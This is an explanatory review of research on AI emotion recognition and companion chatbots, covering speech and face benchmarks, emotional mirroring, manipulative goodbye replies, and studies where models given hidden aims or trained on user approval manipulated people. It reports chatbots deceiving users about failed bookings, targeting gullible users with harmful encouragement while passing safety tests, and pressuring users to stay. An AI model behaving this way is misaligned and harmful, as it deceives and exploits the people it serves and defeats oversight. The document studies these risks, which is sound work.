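Emotions are much harder to recognize in natural speech than in acted speech. A common test uses podcast clips with eight possible emotions and averages the F1 scores for each emotion so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. The best system tested in *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.40. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports 0.44 in a competition based on the same podcast collection, above the competition's best published result.

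General-purpose models that accept audio did worse and relied mainly on the words. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested six of them without extra training, and the best scored 0.31 with the recording and 0.26 with only a transcript. On other collections, where the words gave no clue to the emotion, their own small specialised system scored 0.42, compared with 0.28 for the best of these models.

Newer models have the same weakness. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, had a speech program read 353 questions in a calm or frustrated voice, with neutral or frustrated wording. When the wording was neutral, eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Ten human listeners judged a sample of the same voices correctly 65.3% of the time. Seven of the eight models did recognise an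 actor's strong anger in most clips, so they could detect obvious emotion in a voice.

This may be fixable. In the two models whose internals Luo and colleagues could examine, a simple classifier applied to the audio-processing stage identified the frustrated clip in a pair about two-thirds of the time. The signal faded before the model answered, but better training might preserve it.

Even a model that detects distress may not act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) gave four commercial voice systems the role of an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four ended the call as if it were routine in all five trials. When asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of them reliably said yes. The test used synthetic voices and only a few trials.

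Companion apps may read emotions more accurately than models do in these tests. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models are better at comparing two emotional states than at naming the emotion in a single clip. An app that has talked to someone for weeks can compare how they sound now with plenty of earlier speech.

### What benchmarks show about faces

Models' scores for reading emotions in faces depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Researchers who built a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, rated by four psychology experts, concluded that general-purpose models were on average hardly better than guessing. One of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three had to make up the other 22. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, instead asked eleven open models a yes-or-no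 question about each emotion and used the probability they gave to "yes".

Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 between two experts. These averages cover only the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, including anger and amusement. Across all 40 emotions in the benchmark, the experts' agreement was 0.20. Only one model beat the combined judgement of three experts.

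Models also recognise some emotions much better than others. According to *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), most models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time but almost never recognised contempt. On harder collections of photographs, the best models were correct about half the time.

None of this shows that a model can tell what someone feels. The portraits in Hallmen and colleagues' test depict people who do not exist, so there was no actual feeling to identify. The researchers state that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression, and they cite evidence that facial movements don't match emotion categories reliably enough to infer emotion from them. For example, people smile out of politeness and sit still when they are miserable. Similar doubts about the science helped persuade the EU to restrict emotion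 recognition at work and in schools.

Observers often disagree even about what an expression looks like, and a chatbot that confidently reports one emotion from a webcam hides this disagreement. In *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), 203 people acted out 40 emoji on video, software transferred their movements to a synthetic face, and about 30 others judged each clip. Their agreement on the best label was 0.305, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

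### Do companion apps mirror their users?

A chatbot can mirror what a user expresses even if it misjudges what the user feels. The largest study of emotional mirroring, *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), uses screenshots of conversations that people chose to post in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about apps such as Replika and Character.AI. An image-reading model transcribed more than 30,000 of them with about 90% accuracy. A classifier then scored every message from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions.

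The chatbots partly mirrored the emotions in their users' messages, and they seem to have echoed pleasant feelings more strongly than hostile ones. When a user's joy score was 0.6 higher, the chatbot's next message scored about 0.20 higher on joy. For anger, the chatbot's score rose by only about 0.07. Overall, chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users and more joy, optimism and sadness.

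Chu and colleagues also found that the chatbot's score rose above its usual level after a user's sudden burst of feeling, and they say this means chatbots amplify users' emotions. The rise shows that the chatbot reacted, but amplification would require it to express more of the emotion than the user did, and the partial rises suggest it expressed less. The average similarity score of 0.46 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested whether it was above zero, and emotion scores that are never negative can't produce a similarity below zero.

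A better test compared real conversations with randomly matched ones. The emotions of users and chatbots followed each other more closely in the real conversations, so the chatbots were not just sending everyone the same cheerful replies. Some of this similarity may come from the subject of the conversation, since two sides of a role-played fight will both use angry words even if neither is responding to a feeling.

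A chatbot that matches users' emotions on average can still give terrible individual replies. In one exchange, a user described a plan to attempt suicide that night, and the chatbot answered only "Goodbye".

The screenshots are not a fair sample of companion chats. People post conversations that are funny, shocking or touching, so extreme exchanges are overrepresented, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. The median excerpt had only five turns, and the apps have changed since 2023. The study is good evidence that mirroring occurred in thousands of published exchanges, but it cannot show how common mirroring is in private ones or whether it made anyone more attached.

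For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) simulated users instead of relying on screenshots that people had chosen to share. They created nine characters with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the incel movement. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the characters. A second program checked that each message stayed in character. After some ordinary introductory conversation, the characters took Replika through 25 risky scenarios, producing 1,674 pairs of messages.

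Replika did not closely mirror the characters' emotions. Its messages were mostly curious (39.8%) or caring (20.7%), whereas the characters' messages were most often neutral or expressed approval, desire or confusion. Curiosity keeps a person talking, and a distressed person might hope for care. Replika almost never expressed disapproval, even when a character proposed something dangerous.

GPT-5 classified 90.9% of Replika's replies as "supportive reinforcement and mirroring". This category combines comfort, agreement and repetition of what the user said, so the figure does not measure emotional mirroring alone. Replika more often endorsed a character's plan than matched the character's feeling. When a character with an eating disorder felt guilty about eating and planned to skip food for a day, Replika promised to support the plan. When a depressed character withdrew from other people,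 it replied, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

GPT-5 judged 15.2% of all replies harmful, and 65.8% of replies after a character said they intended to do something risky. The four scenarios written specifically for anxiety produced no harmful replies. On Character.AI, the same characters received harmful replies 35.7% of the time. The most common emotional categories there were neutral (46.9%) and caring (15.1%).

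These harm rates are less certain than they look. GPT-5's safety labels matched human judgement in 86.8% of 250 checked cases, but if about 15% of replies are harmful, a program that called every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time. Juneja and Lomidze also deliberately chose dangerous subjects and set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The rates therefore come from a stress test and could be much lower for ordinary users.

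## How could these abilities be turned against users?

Researchers built PEGS, PAIR and EmoStance to comfort or help people. A company could use the same techniques against users by changing its chatbot's goal. Training can also produce manipulation that the company didn't intend, and criminals can use a chatbot to win a victim's trust.

### Changing the goal

In *CheerBots*, Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a group of chatbots to improve a user's mood. In one example, someone has failed an exam. "Again? You should have passed!" and "Don't worry. You will pass next time" are both relevant replies, but only the kinder one is likely to make the person feel better.

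To teach the chatbots this difference, the researchers needed to measure the effect of a reply. A classifier first estimates the emotion in the user's message and its valence. Another program picks an emotion for the reply, and the chatbot writes or retrieves a reply that expresses it. A language model playing the user then responds, and the classifier estimates the valence of that response. The reward is the change in valence:

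Reward = valence of the user's response − valence of the user's first message

The paper's scale gives "afraid" a valence of −0.12 and "joyful" a valence of 0.85. The chatbot would therefore receive a reward of 0.97 if a simulated user went from afraid to joyful.

Only the program that picks the emotion learned from this reward. At first it spread its choices evenly, but after training it favoured emotions such as joy, pride and care. Over three exchanges, the average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.32 in the best version. Human raters found this version's replies more empathetic than an earlier system's in 50.5% of comparisons and less empathetic in 31.3%.

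Training with this reward also made the chatbot worse at recognizing how a sympathetic person had replied. One version's accuracy at picking the human listener's real reply out of 100 candidates fell from 65% to 25%. Jhan and colleagues attribute the drop to the program learning to choose emotions that raised the reward over emotions that suited the conversation.

Jhan and colleagues warn that someone could reward negativity instead, to make users angry, sad or anxious. This would mean swapping the two terms in the reward formula. The classifier, the simulated user and the stored conversations could all stay the same, and training with the original reward took at most two and a half days on one graphics processor. However, the researchers did not build a hostile version, and they measured the reward on a simulated user, so their work does not show how well a reversed CheerBot would upset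 real people.

A company has little reason to make its customers miserable, but it may want them to stay longer. In an invented example, the student says goodnight and the chatbot can answer with a waving bear or a crying one. The waving bear scores 0.8 for comfort and 0.3 for extra time in the app. The crying bear scores 0.4 for comfort and 1.0 for extra time. The company multiplies extra time by a weight, w, and adds the result to comfort:

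Total score = comfort + w × extra time

| Weight on extra time | Waving bear | Crying bear | Sticker sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Waving |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Waving |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Crying |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | Crying |

The chatbot picks the crying bear when 0.4 + w exceeds 0.8 + 0.3w, which means w is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. When w is 0.6, comfort still has the larger weight, and the company could truthfully say so while its chatbot sent crying bears to people who were trying to leave. An auditor would therefore learn more from the stickers the chatbot sends than from the weights.

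The threshold also differs between users. If one person tends to stay much longer after seeing the crying bear, so that the bear's score for extra time is 1.5, the chatbot would choose it for that person at any weight above about 0.33. A chatbot that made separate predictions for each user would start sending the crying bear to the most susceptible people first, even if nobody had told it to target them.

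Modern language models follow written instructions, so a company can tell one to pursue a hidden aim and may not need to retrain it. Researchers have given models such instructions in trials with real users.

### Training on approval

A company can end up with a manipulative chatbot even if the goal it trains for sounds harmless. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from its users. Companies have good reasons to try this, because these ratings are free and seem to reflect what customers like.

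Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, a training method called KTO made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
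| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Lie that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

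The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere except in some conversations about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

These simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, but in real therapy-style conversations many people would rate a chatbot poorly for encouraging them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

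Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users approve of harmful encouragement and disapprove of sound advice, while the other 980 do the opposite. In training, the model earns one point for each approval and loses one for each disapproval. It would earn 960 points by giving everyone sound advice, lose 960 by giving everyone harmful encouragement, and earn the full 1,000 by giving each group what it approves of. Training therefore pushes the model towards treating the groups differently, and 98% of users would see nothing wrong because they would receive sound advice.

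The model distinguished the groups using background details about each user, which in the main experiment portrayed gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It also targeted gameable users when the details did not mention gullibility, so it could use other cues that happened to predict approval.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards during training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour made little difference to the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling instead. Users may never notice this kind of manipulation, such as a remark about the weather in New York, whereas they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

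Standard tests would have missed much of this. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often barely changed after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safe examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a company could wrongly conclude that this safeguard had worked.

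The researchers also let a model write private reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive the user for their own good. This looks like intent, one of the four marks that Carroll and his earlier co-authors examined. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from it.

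The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. It involved no real users, and the researchers call their setup for risky choices unrealistic. Training over longer conversations, with up to ten steps, did not produce significantly more harm, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result.

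Some evidence from people and from a widely used chatbot supports this. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval made models better at misleading the people who checked their answers. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* how OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had unintentionally started "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

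### Fraud by outsiders

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal builds an emotional relationship with a victim and then exploits their trust. This takes many hours of patient, friendly conversation, which a language model can supply cheaply.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment that tested whether a language model could win people's trust. The 22 participants believed they were messaging two people. One was a human operator, and the other was a language model imitating the way people text. Participants trusted the model significantly more than the human operator (p = 0.007) and complied with its request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the operator.

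If both partners made the request to all 22 participants, these percentages correspond to about ten and four people. A few different decisions would have changed the gap considerably, and the result also depends on how skilled the human operators were. The experiment measured trust and compliance, not stolen money. Still, a model that did only roughly as well as people could be useful to a criminal because it could hold far more conversations at once.

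The participants did not know that one partner was a program, whereas companion app users usually know they are talking to one. A rule requiring companies to identify their chatbots could help honest businesses keep users informed, but a scammer would ignore it. Safeguards inside a companion app also don't help if the scammer runs a different model and contacts victims by text message.

### Time and money

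In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance and two other advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Replika. One of the groups, Encode, accuses the app of exploiting users for "their time, money, and personal data". Replika did not respond when *TIME* magazine, which first reported the complaint, asked for comment on these allegations.

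The complaint covers alleged deceptive advertising as well as the chatbot's behavior. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), a summary by one of the complainants, Replika's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical study had confirmed, misstated research, and used testimonials from people who did not exist. Such advertising can mislead people before they start using the chatbot.

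The allegations about the Replika app itself are closer to emotional manipulation. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that the chatbot allegedly sends users a blurred "romantic" image, and that tapping it opens a pop-up encouraging them to buy the premium version. The complaint also alleges that users receive messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation.

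The blurred picture is the closest real counterpart to the student's commercial bear. It seems like a gift from a partner, and the user learns the price only after showing interest. If the allegation is true, this tactic hardly depends on reading emotions, because the company only has to know that someone attached to a character will probably want to see a picture from it.

Timing upgrade offers well would require more knowledge of the conversation. However, users of a romantic app have many emotional exchanges, so some offers will appear during them by chance. An investigator could check whether offers appear around emotional moments far more often than random timing would predict, which would be strong evidence that the system exploits those moments. The company's instructions and training goals could then show whether anyone had planned this.

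The complaint also accuses Replika of pressing users to spend more time in the app. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, told Chow that Replika's bots were "love-bombing" people, or sending very intimate messages early on to get them hooked. Chow also cites a 2023 study in which Replika tried to speed up relationships by giving presents and starting conversations about love, and some users became attached within two weeks. Early affection could serve a commercial aim, but a user who chose a romantic companion may also have wanted it, and the number of hours spent in the app can't show which explanation is right.

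Companies can make money from a user's attachment through advertising as well as by selling upgrades. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, is concerned with advertisements that appear as ordinary remarks in a conversation with a companion. A user might accept a recommendation from what feels like a friend without realising that someone paid for it. Figueroa argues that this breaks the boundary between a relationship and a market, and he wants the law to prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations, even when the user pays for a subscription.

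Figueroa argues that losses from this kind of advertising, which may look trivial individually, add up across many users, and that hidden promotion also damages conversation as a place where people can expect sincerity. Some individual losses are larger. He mentions a man whose wife found out that he had spent $10,000 on extras in a virtual-girlfriend app. The amount alone doesn't show that anyone manipulated him, since people also spend heavily on things they freely choose.

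Some of these practices conflict with the FTC's published advice. *Succor Borne Every Minute* tells companies not to use people's attachment to a chatbot to sell them more services or steer them to affiliated businesses. It applies the same principle to how a service responds when a customer tries to cancel. In September 2025, the FTC (2025) also ordered companies that offer AI companions to explain how they make money from user engagement and share users' data. The order sought information and was not a finding against Replika.

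Andrew Ferguson, who had just become head of the FTC when the complaint arrived, argued in 2024 that regulators should not sort people's emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones. His argument is a good reason to be wary of a ban on making users sad or affectionate. It applies less to a rule about the blurred picture, because requiring the app to show the price before the user taps doesn't involve judging anyone's feelings.

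### Confidences

People also tell companion chatbots things they would not tell a shop or a search engine. In the summer of 2025, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US chatbot users about what empathy from AI meant to them and how it affected their privacy. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. Some described grief, trauma or difficult relationships, and one had talked at length about her father's death.

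Hardly any of the participants believed the chatbot felt anything. They divided empathy into understanding, sharing a feeling, caring, expressing support and helping. Most thought AI could not share a feeling or care, but they still valued its understanding and advice. One participant found it easier to confide in a computer program because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Another would open up less if the chatbot seemed robotic.

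Given these answers, a simple reminder that "this is an AI" looks like a weak safeguard for privacy. Most of these users did not believe they were talking to a person, and some liked the chatbot because it wasn't one. Cao and colleagues did not test such reminders, so this is an inference from what people said about themselves.

A few participants made the risky assumption that a company offering an empathetic chatbot would take particular care of their data. A kind tone is no evidence of this, because the language model produces the tone, while the company separately decides how long to keep conversations and who can read them.

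Participants also described losing track of what they were revealing. One said that with an empathetic chatbot "you let down your boundaries a little easier". A few used only text because they thought they were more likely to disclose something by accident when speaking. Most did nothing to protect themselves, although according to the paper's discussion section it was almost all.

Empathy sometimes made people more guarded. When a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with a user's frustration, a few participants felt it was managing their reaction instead of fixing the mistake. One said this made her less willing to open up. Kind words seem to encourage disclosure mainly when users also think the chatbot is listening or helping.

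The interviews cannot show how much empathy increases disclosure, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic, relied on their memories, and made no comparison with a colder chatbot. The study documents a vulnerability rather than a case of manipulation, since it did not examine a company that was trying to extract information.

Such a company could use what people confide to target its other forms of influence more precisely. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could identify which users would approve of harmful advice from only some background details. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening provides far more, including what she fears, whom she misses and when she feels most alone. The chatbot could use this information to comfort her or to choose the best moment to sell her something.

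Good advice often depends on personal details, so asking for them is not suspicious in itself. Cao and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether a chatbot seeks details it does not need, such as when someone only wants to vent. Auditors could also check whether it keeps asking after the user declines to say more, or brings up sensitive information from an unrelated conversation. The researchers have not yet tested these checks.

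## Does emotional pressure from a chatbot change what people do?

Goodbyes are a good test of whether emotional pressure changes what people do, because the user has just said she wants to leave. If the student types that she is going to bed and the chatbot talks her into staying, it has clearly worked against her wishes.

People sometimes say goodbye to chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched more than 25,000 conversations for 60 parting expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companion chatbots. The rate rose with conversation length and passed 50% in the longest conversations.

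### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation. Two of the researchers independently judged all 1,200 replies.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, produced no manipulative replies. A public benefit corporation runs Flourish as a wellness service, and the app sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to show that the business model caused the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

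The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, in about a third of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user abandoned it, or pressed the user with questions that seemed to demand an answer. Some played on the fear of missing out. In the paper's example, a companion mentions a selfie it took that day and asks whether the user wants to see it. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot said or implied that the user could not leave without its permission, for instance by describing how it grabbed the user's arm. In a few replies, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

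The companion has no face to photograph, so the selfie is invented, like the sandcastles in the training dialogues for PEGS. As with the blurred picture in the complaint against Replika, the user has to do something before finding out what the selfie shows.

The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but no human users took part in the audit. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from the screen. Users create many of these characters, and some people may want a jealous character who objects when they leave. That could account for part of the high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie. It doesn't explain Replika's rate well, because Replika offers each user one supportive companion and still gave manipulative replies to almost a third of goodbyes.

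The audit can't show whether this behaviour came from the apps' instructions, a reward for engagement or imitation of the training text. It appeared after only four exchanges with a new user.

### What kept people talking

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared immediately. Participants knew they could leave or keep chatting, and the chat could continue for up to ten more minutes. They received a small bonus for the extra time but learned about the bonus only afterwards.

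The table combines the audit, this experiment and a later experiment in which 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after it | Seconds spent after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
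| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at "one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The mildest reply was by far the most effective. In it, Jessie accepted the goodbye but added that she wanted to say one more thing. Participants then sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. These messages averaged fewer than five words each. Part of the increase is built into the tactic, because a user has to send at least one message to find out what the "one more thing" is.

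The researchers asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a feeling:

Indirect effect = a × b

Let a be how much the reply changes a feeling, and b how much longer people stay for each extra point of it. The feeling mediates the reply's effect on how long people stay only if both a and b differ from zero. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised average curiosity from 52.5 to 67.7 on a 100-point scale among those who had chatted for 15 minutes. Each extra point of curiosity was associated with staying about 0.41 seconds longer, so the indirect effect, a × b, was roughly 15.2 × 0.41, or 6.2 seconds.

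De Freitas and colleagues describe curiosity as one of two causes of the effect. There is good evidence that it played a part, but its estimated contribution was only 6 seconds. In the original experiment, the same reply kept people for 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell. If the total was similar in the follow-up, measured curiosity explains less than a tenth of it. The true share may be larger, because curiosity was hard to separate from expected enjoyment (r = .74) and participants rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended.

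The other factor was anger, which helped to explain why people sent more messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not why they spent more time. This fits with people sending short, irritated answers. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", after Jessie pleaded that she existed only for the user.

Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. In the follow-up, people expected to enjoy a longer conversation about equally whether Jessie had teased them or said a plain goodbye. If the teasing had made the chat more fun, a company could argue that the tactic wasn't manipulative because it gave people more of something they liked.

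Guilt did not explain any of the effects either, even for the pleading reply. The researchers had expected this, since people mostly feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and the participants had started talking to Jessie only 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react quite differently to the same plea. The follow-up found no difference in how well the "one more thing" reply worked after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but ten extra minutes is too little time to form a close relationship, and the follow-up did not include the pleading reply.

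Politeness probably explains part of what curiosity and anger do not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, 50 for each tactic. They classified 43% of the responses as polite, 31% as curious and 15% as negative. Even after Jessie grabbed their arm, 43.5% of these participants were polite, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had felt obliged to answer, so they could not test this explanation.

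### The cost to the user and to the company

In 75% of these 250 conversations, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, so many of the extra messages were second goodbyes. The tactics delayed people but rarely changed their minds about leaving, and for most of them the harm was modest. If the student said goodnight to her chatbot every night and lost 82 seconds each time, she would lose a little over eight hours in a year. Even that estimate assumes the tactic kept working, and most people would presumably stop falling for it after a few disappointing revelations.

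Besides taking up people's time, such replies may upset them. After the experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, and others called their versions clingy or possessive. One was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. A person with that history could find even a few seconds of the exchange upsetting, and none of the experiment's measures would have recorded it.

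Companies take a risk with the cruder tactics. People who read the exchange in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm rated their intention to quit at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. They were also more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Pleading had similar effects. The "one more thing" reply did not significantly change any of these ratings, although participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

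The reply that kept people longest also did the company the least harm. A company that compared different replies and kept the most profitable would probably end up with it, even if nobody decided to manipulate customers. Something similar happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, where a chatbot stopped telling lies that a filter could catch and misled people more subtly instead. Customers' dislike of manipulation may push companies to drop the arm-grabbing replies, but it gives them little reason to drop the teasing ones.

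These ratings come from people who read two lines of text about an invented company. They had no companion to lose, and someone attached to one might tolerate far worse before leaving.

### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim

A chatbot that gives bad advice could do more damage than one that delays a goodbye. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 233 people advice from one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

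About half of the participants worked on emotional problems and the rest on purchases. The emotional problems were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work. Each problem came with four possible responses. The best was to deal with it actively, for example by looking at it differently and turning to supportive people. The others were to withdraw, to vent without reflecting, or to blame oneself. One of the purchases was a fitness tracker, for which the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but an ongoing subscription.

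Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The instructions for the manipulative versions assigned 100 points for getting the person to favour the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. All three versions received the participant's scores on a short personality test.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
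|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

Giving the chatbot a hidden aim roughly tripled the rate of harmful shifts on emotional problems, but few participants seem to have noticed the aim. Among those who discussed an emotional problem with the version that had only a hidden aim, about 86% called it helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral version. When describing their general impressions, 8% of the hidden-aim group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Others may have had suspicions they didn't mention, since nobody asked about one directly.

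For purchases, the paper's abstract puts harmful shifts at 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the main text has 28.3% and 61.4%. The main text is more likely to be right, because its three figures average close to the 49.4% reported for all purchases together, while the abstract's average nearly 53%. The effect is large either way, and the figures for emotional problems are the same in both places.

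A few features of the design make the results look more dramatic than they are. Each group had only about 39 people, although each person made three decisions. A "harmful shift" also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so it does not always mean that the chatbot talked someone out of a good choice. Most importantly, participants were deciding for an imaginary user whose question the researchers had written, so a participant who decided that this user should avoid a friend after a quarrel did not lose a friend of their own.

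Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people with current mental or physical illnesses to protect them from distress. As a result, the study provides little evidence about the people whom a manipulative companion may harm most.

### Do manipulative tactics make a chatbot more effective?

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people shifted towards harmful options. The version without the list could also use manipulation tactics, so this doesn't show that they don't work. It was instructed to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses and to choose a strategy before each reply. GPT-4o's training text already contained many examples of manipulation, so a list added little. The result suggests that a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to build a manipulative chatbot, because a hidden goal in the instructions may be enough.

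The version with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. On emotional problems, 45.8% of its replies used what the researchers call pleasure induction, and only 5.1% used a guilt trip. Most of its influence would therefore have looked like ordinary warmth to the user.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of how well manipulative tactics work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their position on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, before and after learning more about it. Some learned by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

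The researchers gave Gemini the same sort of hidden goal with two different instructions. One told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The other told it not to deceive people or make up information. Another language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under the first instruction and in 8.8% under the second, so a hidden goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

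The manipulative instruction led Gemini to give more than three times as many manipulative replies, but did not make it significantly more effective at changing people's views on public policy. Both versions of Gemini changed those views more than the cards did. In the other domains, the instruction made Gemini more effective on some measures. For instance, it strengthened more people's existing views about investments and reversed more people's views about supplements.

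How often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds are thus separate questions, and the researchers recommend measuring both. Their analysis of individual tactics supports this distinction. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when Gemini disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the resistance.

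Even so, the results fit the experiments on goodbyes, where pleading kept people for less time than any other tactic and put many of them off the app. Overt emotional pressure seems to be one of the less effective ways to influence a stranger. Hints, pleasant suggestions and one-sided arguments seem to work better, and they are harder to recognise as manipulation.

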